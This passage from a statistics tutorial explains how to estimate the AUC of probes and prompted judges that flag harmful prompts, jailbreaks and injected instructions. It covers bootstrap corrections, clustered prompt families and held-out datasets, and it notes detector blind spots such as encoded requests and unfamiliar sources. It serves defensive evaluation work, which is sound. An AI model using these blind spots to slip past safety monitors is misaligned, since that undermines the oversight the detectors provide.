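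Copies distort performance estimates more when they appear in both the training data and the final test data. In *Machine Learning Applied to Montreal Cognitive Assessment Subdomains for Differential Diagnosis*, Olanrewaju and Mbue (2026) tried to predict which of seven diagnostic groups each of 64 patients belonged to from their scores on a short cognitive test. Under fivefold cross-validation, a neural network was right for 31.5% of the patients, worse than always answering "Parkinson's disease". They then drew 220 rows with replacement from the 64 patients and evaluated the models on the expanded table. The network's accuracy rose to 58.2%, and the best F1 score, averaged over the diagnoses, rose from 0.362 to 0.558.

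The expanded table contained no new patients. In a fivefold split of 220 rows drawn from the same 64 patients, about 94% of the test rows would have an exact copy in the training folds. Olanrewaju and Mbue attribute the rise to these copies and present the higher figures as a warning. An out-of-bag estimate would avoid the error, but 220 draws would leave out only about two patients for testing.

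The order of steps matters when a dataset contains several versions of the same case. *Stable warfarin dose prediction in sub‐Saharan African patients* used three versions of each patient's record, with missing values filled in differently. The researchers resampled first and combined the versions afterwards, to keep the same patient from appearing in both the bootstrap sample and the left-out data. A safety team that expands its harmful prompts by having a language model rewrite them should likewise draw the original prompts first, then add rewrites of only the prompts drawn. Prompts that share a template without being copies need similar care.

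### Choices that nobody can rerun

Some procedures can be repeated in principle but take too much compute. Suppose fine-tuning a guard model takes eight hours and the team wants to compare four training mixes. Nested fivefold cross-validation would take 106 fine-tuning runs, or 35 days on one machine. If the team fixes the mix in advance, ordinary fivefold cross-validation and the final model take six runs, or two days. When compute is limited, fixing the mix may be better than choosing the best of the four and estimating its performance badly.

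Human decisions are a more fundamental problem. Suppose an engineer tests a judge prompt on 20 positives and 1,000 negatives and finds that one positive, a request written in cipher, scores below every negative. The engineer adds a sentence about encoded text, which moves the request to the top of the ranking and raises the AUC by 0.05. The new sentence may help with encoded requests in general or only with that one, and the engineer can't tell which from the same 20 positives.

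To repeat this step in a resample, the engineer would have to rewrite the prompt without having seen the left-out items. The engineer can't forget the errors they have already read, and a second engineer might write a different prompt. Bootstrapping the scores of the final prompt does not remove the optimism.

Saving every version of the prompt helps only partly. The correction by Tsamardinos and colleagues could then account for picking the best of, for example, twelve versions, but not for the engineer having written the twelfth after reading the errors of the first eleven. The twelfth version already reflects the left-out items, so its corrected AUC would probably still be too high.

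If an automatic optimiser rewords the judge's prompt, the team can rerun the optimiser on each resample and treat the judge like any other tuned detector, as long as no person steers the optimiser using errors on the left-out items.

### A locked test set

Once a person has edited the detector, its AUC has to be estimated on items that person never saw. The team can collect these after freezing the detector, or set them aside at the start as a locked test set. Tsamardinos and colleagues say the simplest way to avoid selection bias is to evaluate a single model on a second, untouched set.

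Positives locked away for the final test can't be used to tune or select the detector. If a team locks away 20 of its 40 positives, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.034. If it locks away only 10, the standard error rises to 0.048, and the lower 95% limit for a perfect ranking falls from 0.83 to 0.69.

A probe also can't train on the locked positives. Judging by Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, locking half might lower the AUC by roughly 0.026, although those experiments had at most ten positives. The team can recover the loss by retraining with exactly the same recipe on all 40 positives after the test. The locked result then describes the earlier probe and will usually slightly underestimate the new probe's AUC.

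A prompted judge does not train on positives, so locking them away for testing only prevents the engineer from learning from the judge's errors on them. A probe would also lose training data, so a locked set suits a hand-edited judge better than a probe. With 20 positives and a probe whose entire procedure a program can repeat, nested resampling is usually the better choice.

A locked set gives an unbiased result only if it has no influence on the choice of detector. If a team runs ten finalists on it and deploys the best, that detector's result has the full bias shown in the table above. To avoid this, the team can pick one finalist using the other data and score only that one. If an engineer then reads the errors and edits the prompt, the locked items become development data, and the next version needs new locked items.

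The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the locked set proves too small. *A Scaled Proteomic Discovery Study for Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Markers* withheld a validation set to compare a protein-based classifier with an existing risk score. Before opening it, the researchers planned that if the comparison had too little statistical power and showed no significant difference, they would use all the data with the bootstrap correction of Tsamardinos and colleagues. Planning this in advance prevented them from choosing whichever method gave the best result. But a fallback used only after an unfavourable test gives the classifier a second chance to show a significant difference, so a team that uses one should report both results.

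## An uncertainty interval for a corrected AUC

Resampling a list of scores gives an interval for a fixed detector's AUC. An interval for a corrected AUC, such as a .632+ or leave-pair-out estimate, is harder to compute because the estimate comes from many refitted detectors. Several methods work well for models with a few predictors, but most of them fail for a probe that separates its training data perfectly, and one gives an interval of zero width.

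### Percentiles of the out-of-bag AUCs

Running 1,000 resamples produces 1,000 out-of-bag AUCs. The middle 95% of these AUCs is not a confidence interval, although it looks like the percentile interval for a fixed detector and a team might report it with the mean of the AUCs as the estimate.

In the percentile interval for a fixed detector, each bootstrap AUC recomputes the whole estimate from as many items as the original. Here the estimate is the mean of the out-of-bag AUCs over all the resamples, and each out-of-bag AUC contributes only one value to that mean. With 20 positives, each value comes from one detector trained on about 13 distinct positives and tested on about 7 others. The middle 95% of the out-of-bag AUCs therefore shows how much the AUC varies between small splits of the same data, whereas a confidence interval should reflect how much the mean would vary between datasets.

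A simple case shows the size of the difference. Suppose refitting barely changes the scores, so each positive always outscores the same share of the negatives, and these shares have variance $s^2$. The mean share of all $m$ positives then has variance $s^2/m$. An out-of-bag AUC averages only about 36.8% of the shares, and its variance around the full mean is

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\left(\frac{1}{0.368}-1\right)=1.72\,\frac{s^2}{m}$$

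The spread is therefore about 1.3 times the standard error. The same ratio holds for the negatives, and differences between the refitted detectors widen the spread further. Efron and Tibshirani's error rates fit this pattern. The resampling noise in those rates implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 between single resamples, compared with about 0.10 for the estimate.

The percentiles can give an interval that is too narrow, though. If the refitted detectors rank every left-out item perfectly, the interval runs from 1 to 1. The percentiles also lie around the out-of-bag AUC, which is usually too low, so they are not a suitable interval for a .632+ estimate.

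Dividing the spread by the square root of 1,000 is a worse mistake. The result is the random error from using 1,000 resamples instead of infinitely many. A team could make this error as small as it liked by running more resamples, without labelling another prompt.

### Standard errors for resampling estimates

The leave-pair-out bootstrap has a usable standard error. The method measures how much the estimate would change if one item had slightly more weight in the data. This change is the item's influence, and the squared influences add up to the variance.

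For the out-of-bag error rate, Efron and Tibshirani give the influence of item $i$ as

$$D_i=\frac1n\left(2+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)(\hat e_i-\hat e)+\frac{\sum_b (N_i^b-\bar N_i)\,q_b}{\sum_b I_i^b},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_i D_i^2}$$

Here $\hat e_i$ is the error rate on item $i$ over the resamples that left it out, and $\hat e$ is the overall out-of-bag error rate. The number of copies of item $i$ in resample $b$ is $N_i^b$, its average over resamples is $\bar N_i$, and $I_i^b$ is 1 if the resample left the item out and 0 otherwise. The number of errors that classifier $b$ made on its left-out items, divided by $n$, is $q_b$. The first term reflects how hard the item is to classify, and the second reflects how the errors change when a classifier trains on more copies of it. Treating the $\hat e_i$ as independent ignores this training effect and usually gives too small a standard error.

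The calculation needs no extra refits, but it needs many resamples. On one dataset of 20 items, even after a correction for resampling noise, the formula gave a standard error of 0.161 from 50 resamples, 0.115 from 100 and 0.097 from 1,000. The actual standard deviation over repeated datasets was 0.110.

Yousef and two colleagues extended the method to AUC in 2005. In the simulation with 20 items per class and four features, the leave-pair-out bootstrap estimate of the linear classifier's AUC had an actual standard deviation of 0.088, and the estimated standard errors averaged 0.090. The figures for the quadratic classifier were 0.094 and 0.100. The method overestimated more for the difference between the two classifiers' AUCs, averaging 0.071 when the actual standard deviation was 0.053, so it would miss some real differences.

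The method does not apply directly to the .632+ estimate, because the apparent AUC is not smooth. Efron and Tibshirani suggest multiplying the standard error of the out-of-bag error rate by the ratio of the .632+ estimate to the out-of-bag estimate, because the two estimates varied by nearly the same percentage in their experiments.

They made this suggestion for error rates, and it is unclear whether the ratio for AUC should use the AUCs or their distances from 1. Yousef's first simulation makes it possible to check both:

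| Size | Actual SD, out-of-bag | Actual SD, .632+ | Rescaled by 1 − AUC | Rescaled by AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.103 |
| 40 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.047 |

Using the out-of-bag standard error unchanged is simpler than either version of the rescaling and about as accurate. At every size from 20 to 100, the standard deviation of the out-of-bag AUC was between 5% below and 12% above that of the .632+ estimate.

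For a probe whose apparent AUC is always 1, the .632+ estimate depends only on the out-of-bag AUC, so calculus gives the exact multiplier:

$$\frac{dA_{.632+}}{dA_{\text{oob}}}=\frac{0.632}{(0.264+0.736\,A_{\text{oob}})^2}$$

At an out-of-bag AUC of 0.90, this is 0.74, while rescaling by 1 − AUC gives 0.68. The smaller standard error depends on the learning curve that the formula assumes, so it does not mean the estimate is more precise. This is another reason to use the out-of-bag standard error unchanged.

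### Why cross-validation has no unbiased variance estimate

Many teams report the standard deviation of the AUCs from five folds, or divide it by $\sqrt5$ and call that the standard error. Yousef warns that such formulas ignore the correlation between folds, and cites Bengio and Grandvalet's 2004 theorem that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

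The difficulty shows up in a short calculation. Let each fold's AUC have variance $\sigma^2$ over repeated datasets, and let any two folds have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\{1+(k-1)\rho\}$$

The variance of the mean AUC over $k$ folds is usually estimated by the sample variance of the fold AUCs divided by $k$. This estimate averages $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one fold's AUC and $\rho$ is the correlation between folds. The folds are correlated because their detectors share most of their training items, and each fold's test items help to train the other detectors. With five folds and a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is $1.8\sigma^2/5$ but the estimate averages $0.8\sigma^2/5$, so the standard error is about a third too small. One dataset provides only one set of folds, and $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ cannot be estimated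 separately from the spread within that set.

The theorem means that no software can compute a standard error for cross-validation that is correct on average for all data. A slightly biased estimate may still be good enough, and extra assumptions can make an unbiased one possible.

### Four bootstrap intervals

Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020) proposed the location-shifted and two-stage intervals in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*. Both intervals work with Harrell's, the .632 or the .632+ correction. Takano and colleagues added the nested error interval and showed that the optimism error interval, which other researchers had already used, approximates it. Both error intervals use Harrell's correction.

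All four methods start from the same quantities. $A_{\text{app}}$ is the apparent AUC and $\hat A_c$ is the corrected AUC. For each bootstrap sample $b$, $A_b$ is the refitted detector's AUC on that sample, and $T_b$ is its AUC on the original data. $\hat A_c^{(b)}$ is the corrected AUC computed as if sample $b$ were the whole dataset. Computing it requires another round of resampling within sample $b$. Each method computes one value per bootstrap sample, and the interval is the middle 95% of those values.

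| Interval | Value from sample $b$ | Target | Refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-shifted | $\hat A_c+A_b-A_{\text{app}}$ | Average-procedure AUC | about 1,000 |
| Two-stage | $\hat A_c^{(b)}$ | Average-procedure AUC | about 100,000 |
| Optimism error | $A_{\text{app}}-(A_b-T_b)$ | Final-detector AUC | about 1,000 |
| Nested error | $\hat A_c-(\hat A_c^{(b)}-T_b)$ | Final-detector AUC | about 100,000 |

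The location-shifted interval is the percentile interval for the apparent AUC, moved down by the estimated optimism. It is as wide as the uncorrected interval, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the correction. The two-stage interval includes that uncertainty, because computing it repeats the entire correction on every bootstrap sample.

The nested error interval treats the original data as the population, so $T_b$ is the true AUC of the detector fitted to sample $b$. The difference $\hat A_c^{(b)}-T_b$ is then the correction's error, and the method subtracts these errors from the corrected AUC computed from the original data. The optimism error interval avoids the inner round by assuming that the correction is the same size in every bootstrap sample.

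The refit counts are for 1,000 bootstrap samples, with 100 inner samples in each for the nested methods. Noma and colleagues used 1,000 inner samples in their simulations, which meant a million refits per dataset, but found that the limits hardly changed with 100 or 200. The number of outer samples matters more, and they advise at least 1,000. At a tenth of a second per refit, 1,000 refits take under two minutes, and the 100,000 refits for a nested method take nearly three hours. If each refit includes a fivefold search over 160 probe settings, a nested method takes about three months.

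Takano and colleagues' large-sample argument, mentioned in the first section, explains the targets. Let $A_\infty$ be the AUC that the procedure would reach with unlimited data. Let $T$ be the effect of this training sample on the detector's true AUC, and $E$ the effect of chance variation in the items that measure it. To a first approximation,

$$\hat A_c\approx A_\infty+T+E,\qquad \text{final-detector AUC}\approx A_\infty+T,\qquad \text{average-procedure AUC}\approx A_\infty$$

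The corrected estimate therefore differs from the final-detector AUC by $E$ and from the average-procedure AUC by $T+E$. The nested error and optimism error intervals account for the variation in $E$, while the two-stage and location-shifted intervals account for the variation in $T+E$.

Harrell proposed asymmetric limits that use the same $A_b$ and $T_b$, with $T_b$ multiplied by a constant. Takano and colleagues recommend setting the constant to 1, which in large samples gives the same limits as the optimism error interval.

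### Coverage for models with a few predictors

Both papers simulated data based on the heart-attack trial that Iba and colleagues used, and fitted logistic regression without a penalty. Noma and colleagues ran 56 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. The scenarios had 8 or 17 predictors, and 1 in 8 or 1 in 16 patients died. Takano and colleagues ran 21 similar scenarios and 49 with artificial predictors, including some in which the fitted model left out a real effect.

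In most of Noma and colleagues' scenarios, the uncorrected intervals, DeLong and percentile, around the apparent AUC covered the true value too rarely. The table summarises their results for the corrected intervals. The last column compares interval widths, using Takano and colleagues' results from a scenario with eight yes-or-no predictors and a true AUC of about 0.75.

| Events per variable | Location-shifted coverage | Two-stage coverage | Width of optimism error interval relative to nested error |
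|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly too low | Valid with .632+, too low with Harrell's correction, too low in a few scenarios with .632 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Clearly too low | Around 95% | 0.82 |
| 5 | Somewhat too low | Around 95% | 0.84 |
| 10 | Acceptable | Around 95% | 0.90 |
| 20 | Good | Around 95% | 0.94 |
| 40 | Good | Around 95% | 0.97 |

In Takano and colleagues' simulations, the nested error interval generally had coverage closest to 95% when events per variable were low. The optimism error interval had lower coverage, and the two-stage and location-shifted intervals usually had lower coverage still. The differences became small as events per variable rose.

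The widths roughly indicate how much coverage the shortcut loses. If the nested error interval had exactly 95% coverage and the errors were normal, an interval 0.77 times as wide would cover the true value about 87% of the time, and one 0.90 times as wide would cover it about 92% of the time.

Even the results at one event per variable make the methods look better than they are, because Takano and colleagues' coverage figures leave out the datasets that failed to produce an interval. In their worst scenario, only 80.5% of the datasets produced an interval. In the rest, too many of the refits failed to converge. Perfect separation is a common cause of such failures, and it is normal for a probe.

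On the real heart-attack data, the choice of method made little difference. With 17 predictors and 135 deaths, or about 8 events per variable, Harrell's correction lowered the AUC from 0.832 to 0.811, and the intervals were:

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested error | 0.776 | 0.848 | 0.072 |
| Optimism error | 0.777 | 0.845 | 0.068 |
| Two-stage | 0.783 | 0.856 | 0.073 |
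| Location-shifted | 0.785 | 0.856 | 0.071 |
| DeLong, uncorrected | 0.796 | 0.867 | 0.071 |

The DeLong interval has about the right width but is in the wrong place.

### Why the two papers do not contradict each other

Noma and colleagues recommend the two-stage interval, but Takano and colleagues argue that it describes the wrong kind of variation for the final detector. Noma and colleagues measured coverage against the AUC on 500,000 new observations. They probably computed this AUC separately for each fitted model. If so, it is the final detector's AUC, and the two-stage interval covered it well despite being designed for a different target.

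Theory predicts this result when there is enough data. A logistic regression of the correct form with the right coefficients ranks patients by their true risk, and no other ranking has a higher AUC. Because the right coefficients maximize the AUC, small errors in them hardly change it. $T$ is therefore close to zero, and the errors for both targets reduce to $E$.

The agreement does not extend to the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted probabilities are too extreme. For the slope, $T$ and $E$ cancel, and the two-stage interval becomes far too narrow. At 40 events per variable, it covered the final model's slope only about 15% to 20% of the time.

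The large-sample argument no longer applies at one event per variable. Even so, both papers found that the two-stage interval built on Harrell's correction contains the true AUC too rarely. The version built on .632+ had adequate coverage, but Takano and colleagues did not test it. It probably did better because .632+ estimates vary more in small samples, as Iba and colleagues found, which makes the intervals wider. It may also help that .632+ is less optimistic than Harrell's correction when a model overfits badly.

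The two-stage .632+ interval has reasonable support for small models with very few events, but this evidence comes from unpenalised logistic regression with at least one event per variable. A probe with 20 positives and 3,584 weights has about 0.006 events per variable, roughly 180 times below that minimum.

### When every fit separates its training data

If a probe separates any dataset it trains on, then $A_{\text{app}}=1$ and $A_b=1$ in every bootstrap sample. The location-shifted value becomes

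$$\hat A_c+1-1=\hat A_c$$

for every sample. The interval shrinks to a single point, whichever correction the team used. A team that reports an AUC of 0.89 with an interval from 0.89 to 0.89 will probably notice. It may not notice if only a few bootstrap samples fall short of perfect separation and the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.89.

The optimism error value becomes

$$1-(1-T_b)=T_b$$

This interval is more likely to mislead because it has some width and looks plausible. It has the same problem as Harrell's correction, since $T_b$ comes mostly from items the refitted probe was trained on.

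The optimism error interval can miss the true AUC by a wide margin. The memoriser from the cross-validation section has a true AUC of 0.5, but with 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, its $T_b$ averages 0.934 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The interval would run from roughly 0.89 to 0.97.

The nested error interval does slightly better, but not enough. A bootstrap sample contains repeated prompts, so an inner refit has trained on about 80% of the items in it instead of 63%. Harrell's correction inside a bootstrap sample then gives about 0.982, and the nested error interval has its centre near

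$$0.934-(0.982-0.934)=0.886$$

The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Interval for a useless memoriser (true AUC 0.5) | Approximate centre |
|---|---|
| Two-stage, Harrell's correction | 0.98 |
| Optimism error | 0.93 |
| Location-shifted, Harrell's correction | 0.93, with no width |
| Two-stage .632+, copies treated as different items | 0.90 |
| Nested error | 0.89 |
| Two-stage .632+, copies kept together | 0.5 |
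| Location-shifted .632+ | 0.5, with no width |

The two .632+ rows for the two-stage interval differ only in how the code handles copies of a prompt. If the code treats copies as different items, about 47% of the positives left out of an inner sample have an exact copy inside it. The memoriser matches these positives to their copies, so its supposedly out-of-bag AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.86. The .632+ formula then raises that to 0.90. Tracking each prompt's original identity avoids this.

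A penalised probe generalises better than this memoriser, so the errors would be smaller. But they would be in the same direction, and a team can't tell from the interval how large they are. The team can use the apparent AUC to check for the problem. If $A_b$ is 1 in most bootstrap samples, the team should not use the location-shifted, optimism error or nested error interval, or a two-stage interval based on Harrell's correction.

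### A procedure for probes and for smaller models

If a detector has at least 10 positives per coefficient and does not separate its training data, the optimism error interval is a reasonable choice for the final-detector AUC. With between 3 and 10 positives per coefficient, the nested error interval is worth the extra computing time. A team that wants the average-procedure AUC can use the two-stage interval, preferably with .632+ if it has few positives.

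For a probe that separates its training data, the best option is an approximation that uses only held-out scores. The large-sample theory supports it, because the variance of $E$ for AUC is exactly what the DeLong formula estimates. This is why the DeLong interval on the heart-attack data had nearly the same width as the nested error interval. For a probe, the DeLong formula fails on the apparent scores, which are perfect, but it can use the leave-pair-out results instead:

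1. Choose the target, the estimate and the interval before looking at any results.
2. Hold out one positive and a tenth of the negatives at a time, repeating the entire building procedure in each round, until every positive has met every negative.
3. For each positive, compute the share of negatives it outscored while held out. For each negative, compute the share of positives that outscored it.
4. Average the shares to get the AUC, and put them into the DeLong formula to get a standard error.
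5. Convert the standard error to an interval on the logit scale. If the AUC is at or near 1, use the Wilson interval with the number of positives as its sample size.
6. As a check, compute the influence-function standard error from 1,000 stratified bootstrap samples, and use whichever standard error is larger.

Suppose that each of 20 positives outscores some share of 1,000 negatives, and that these shares have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The positives contribute 0.15 / √20, or 0.034, to the standard error, and the negatives add almost nothing. The logit interval runs from 0.81 to 0.95.

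This interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the held-out scores as if they came from one fixed detector. In Yousef's simulation with 20 items per class, the leave-pair-out bootstrap AUC averaged 0.744, with a standard deviation of 0.088. That is about 12% larger than the standard error of 0.079 given by the Hanley-McNeil formula at the same AUC, which also accounts only for variation from sampling the test items. Increasing the standard error in the example by 12% moves the lower limit from 0.81 to 0.80. The underestimate could be larger for a probe with thousands of weights, and none of these studies measured the interval's coverage.

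The influence-function check in step 6 includes each item's effect on training, so it should capture part of the shortfall. It describes variation around the average-procedure AUC, but with few positives the intervals for the two targets need to be similar in width, because the .632+ estimate had almost the same typical error for both in Yousef's simulation.

### Wording an honest report

"AUC 0.90 (95% CI 0.81–0.95, 1,000 bootstrap samples)" could describe almost any method in this section, including the percentiles of the out-of-bag AUCs. A reader needs to know which AUC the interval is for, what the team repeated in each resample, and how many harmful prompts there were. For the probe in the example, a fuller statement might be:

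> This probe has an estimated AUC of 0.90 on new prompts from the same sources (approximate 95% interval 0.81 to 0.95). The estimate comes from leave-pair-out cross-validation on 20 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, which repeated the search over 160 layer and penalty settings in each of 200 rounds. The interval uses the DeLong variance of the held-out results on the logit scale. It may be too narrow because it treats the prompts as independent and the held-out scores as coming from one detector. The apparent AUC was 1.00, the out-of-bag AUC 0.87 and the .632+ estimate 0.91. The method is better at estimating how well this training procedure works with 20 harmful prompts than at detecting whether this particular probe is worse than usual.

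An interval can have correct coverage of the final detector's AUC over many repeated datasets and still not show that this dataset produced a poor probe. This limitation matters most to someone approving the probe. If the approver needs a lower limit above 0.85, this probe has not met the requirement, even though all three corrected estimates are above 0.85.

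## Related prompts and unfamiliar sources

The interval of 0.81 to 0.95 in the sample report above assumes that the 20 harmful prompts are independent draws from the prompts the probe will score in use. Harmful prompts often share a template, seed request, author or source dataset, and 40 related prompts may carry little more information than eight unrelated ones. Prompts in deployment also come from sources outside the test set, and a detector can do much worse on them.

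### Forty prompts from eight requests

Suppose a team writes eight harmful requests and makes five versions of each, which gives 40 positives. The AUC is the average, over these positives, of the share of negatives that each one outscores. Because the team has plenty of negatives, the positives limit the precision of that average. If the detector misses one version of a request, it will probably do badly on the other four.

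Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the shares of two prompts from the same family, $s^2$ the variance of the shares, $m$ the number of positives and $c$ the number in each family. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\{1+(c-1)\rho\}$$

The factor in braces is the design effect. Dividing the number of positives by it gives the effective number, which is how many unrelated prompts would give the same precision. At a correlation of 0.5 the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 prompts give about the same precision as 13 unrelated ones.

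| Within-family correlation | Design effect | Effective number of positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8 |

Writing more versions of the same requests soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five to ten versions of each request raises the effective number of prompts from 13 to only 14.5, and no number of versions can raise it above 16 (8 requests / 0.5). Adding eight new requests with five versions each would raise it to 27.

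Uneven families reduce the effective number further. If one request has 33 versions and the other seven have one each, the effective number at the same correlation is 2.8. The formula still works if $c$ is replaced by the sum of the squared family sizes divided by $m$. Giving each family equal weight would raise the effective number to about 8.5, but the AUC would then describe a prompt from a randomly chosen family instead of a randomly chosen prompt.

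### Standard errors by family

The design effect is useful for planning. Once the scores exist, a team can calculate the standard error without estimating $\rho$. Obuchowski extended the DeLong formula to related items in 1997, in *Nonparametric analysis of clustered ROC curve data*. The extension starts from the same shares, $V_i$ for positives and $W_j$ for negatives, but adds up their deviations from the AUC within each family before squaring:

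$$D_f^{+}=\sum_{i\in f}(V_i-\hat A),\qquad D_f^{-}=\sum_{j\in f}(W_j-\hat A)$$

The variance, as coded in Cleveland Clinic's *FORTRAN Program to Estimate the Area Under the ROC Curve*, is

$$\frac{F_+}{(F_+-1)\,m^2}\sum_f (D_f^{+})^2+\frac{F_-}{(F_--1)\,n^2}\sum_f (D_f^{-})^2+\frac{2F}{(F-1)\,mn}\sum_f D_f^{+}D_f^{-}$$

where $F_+$ families contain positives, $F_-$ contain negatives, and there are $F$ in all. If every item is its own family, this is the ordinary DeLong formula.

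The last term matters when a family contains both classes, for example when a team writes a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt. If a topic raises the scores of all its prompts, its positives outscore more negatives than usual, but fewer positives outscore its negatives. The two deviations have opposite signs, which lowers the variance.

Suppose the eight families have average shares of 1.00, 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.88, 0.77 and 0.68. The AUC is the mean of these averages, 0.90. If the 40 individual shares have a standard deviation of 0.15, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.15 / √40, or 0.024. Because the families are equal in size, the family formula reduces to the standard deviation of the eight averages divided by √8, which is 0.041.

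### What a bootstrap over eight families can deliver

To bootstrap a fixed detector by family, a team draws whole families with replacement, keeps every item in each family drawn, and computes the AUC. It should draw harmful and harmless families separately unless some families contain both classes.

*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated blood tests of 100 animals, with six samples from each. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals when the true AUC was 0.91 and each animal's samples were all positive or all negative.

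| Correlation within an animal | Resample single samples | Resample whole animals | Resample animals, then samples within them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.45 | 75% | 94% | 95% |
| 0.98 | 55% | 94% | 95% |

Resampling within animals as well made the intervals wider, unnecessarily so when the correlation was low. Resampling whole animals was enough.

Eight families are far fewer clusters than a hundred animals, though. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common way of adapting the bootstrap to clustered data is valid only with many clusters. Michael and Tian, in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, calculated 95% confidence regions from variance formulas. Even with 60 clusters, these regions covered the true values only 90% to 92%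 of the time in the hardest settings, where the AUCs were 0.8 and 0.9.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains why percentile intervals are too narrow for small samples. The bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, and the percentile interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard error itself. For the mean of eight normally distributed values, these two effects make the interval 22% too narrow and reduce its coverage to about 89%. Skewed values, which are typical for a good detector, make the problem worse. Hesterberg's remedy is to use more extreme percentiles of the bootstrap results, which for eight families are 0.6% and 99.4% instead of 2.5% and 97.5%.

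For the example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| DeLong on the logit scale, 40 prompts treated as independent | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| Family bootstrap, percentile | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Family bootstrap, Hesterberg's wider percentiles | 0.79 to 0.98 |
| Family formula on the logit scale, multiplier 2.36 | 0.75 to 0.96 |

The multiplier is 2.36 instead of 1.96 because the standard error comes from only eight values, which gives a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The last row is the safest choice here, although none of these studies tested it with so few families. The logit scale is worth keeping for related items too. In Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, an example with 65 arteries from 36 patients has an AUC of 0.984 and a symmetric interval that ends at 1.005. On the logit scale, the interval would run from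 0.942 to 0.996.

If all 40 positives score above every negative, the earlier formula $0.025^{1/m}$ gives a lower limit of 0.91 with $m = 40$. But the formula requires independent comparisons, and eight families provide only eight, so $m = 8$ and the lower limit is 0.63.

A bootstrap over eight families can show how much the AUC depends on one or two requests. In the example, about a third of the draws leave out the family with an average share of 0.68. But no draw can include a ninth kind of request, which a detector might miss completely. With so few families, a list of the eight averages is more informative than any interval.

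### Holding out whole families

Related prompts also bias the estimate when a team fits a probe to them. When leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out one of five versions of a request, the other four stay in the training data, and the probe can rank the fifth correctly because it resembles them. The bootstrap has the same problem. If a team draws 40 prompts individually, about 99% of the left-out positives have a relative in the training sample. These relatives cause the same kind of bias as the exact copies in the section on tuning, but tracking each prompt's identity does not catch them.

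The remedy is to hold out one family and a tenth of the negatives at a time, which takes 80 fits for eight families. Any search over layers or penalties must also keep families together in its inner folds. For an out-of-bag AUC, the team draws eight families with replacement, refits the probe on them, and tests it on the families left out. A draw contains about five distinct families on average, so the refitted probes are trained on much less variety than the final one.

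The right estimate depends on what the detector will face. Holding out single prompts is a fair test if attackers reuse eight known templates with small changes, but if they write new requests, only holding out whole families of prompts is a fair test.

If nobody has recorded which prompts are related, a team can compare texts or activations and group the near-duplicates before splitting the data. It should prefer groups that are too large, because a missed relationship makes the estimated AUC too high.

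### Leaving out whole datasets

A source dataset is the largest kind of family. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026), Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The malicious items included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The harmless items included office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots. Fomin merged two datasets that had the same system prompt and goal, leaving 17 for the evaluation.

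Fomin fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.996 under fivefold cross-validation with all the datasets mixed, and 0.997 on separate test items from six of the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one entire dataset at a time, trained on the others and pooled the results.

The same thing happened with other language models:

| Model | Fivefold cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
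|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the figures in the last column are, if anything, slightly too high.

Individual datasets differ widely from the average. On one mixed collection of prompt injections, accuracy fell from 94.5% on test items from familiar sources to 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 43% of HarmBench's, although both datasets consist largely of direct harmful requests.

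The 95% DeLong interval for the pooled AUC of 0.912 runs from 0.911 to 0.915. It is this narrow because the formula treats 105,000 items as independent. It is not a useful guide to the AUC on an eighteenth source, since results vary so much across the existing 17.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Fomin's explanation starts with the makeup of the benchmark, in which six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A probe that recognises the style of an office email can therefore label every email correctly without detecting harm. The datasets are easy to tell apart, since a second classifier trained on the same activations to identify each item's dataset was right 89% of the time.

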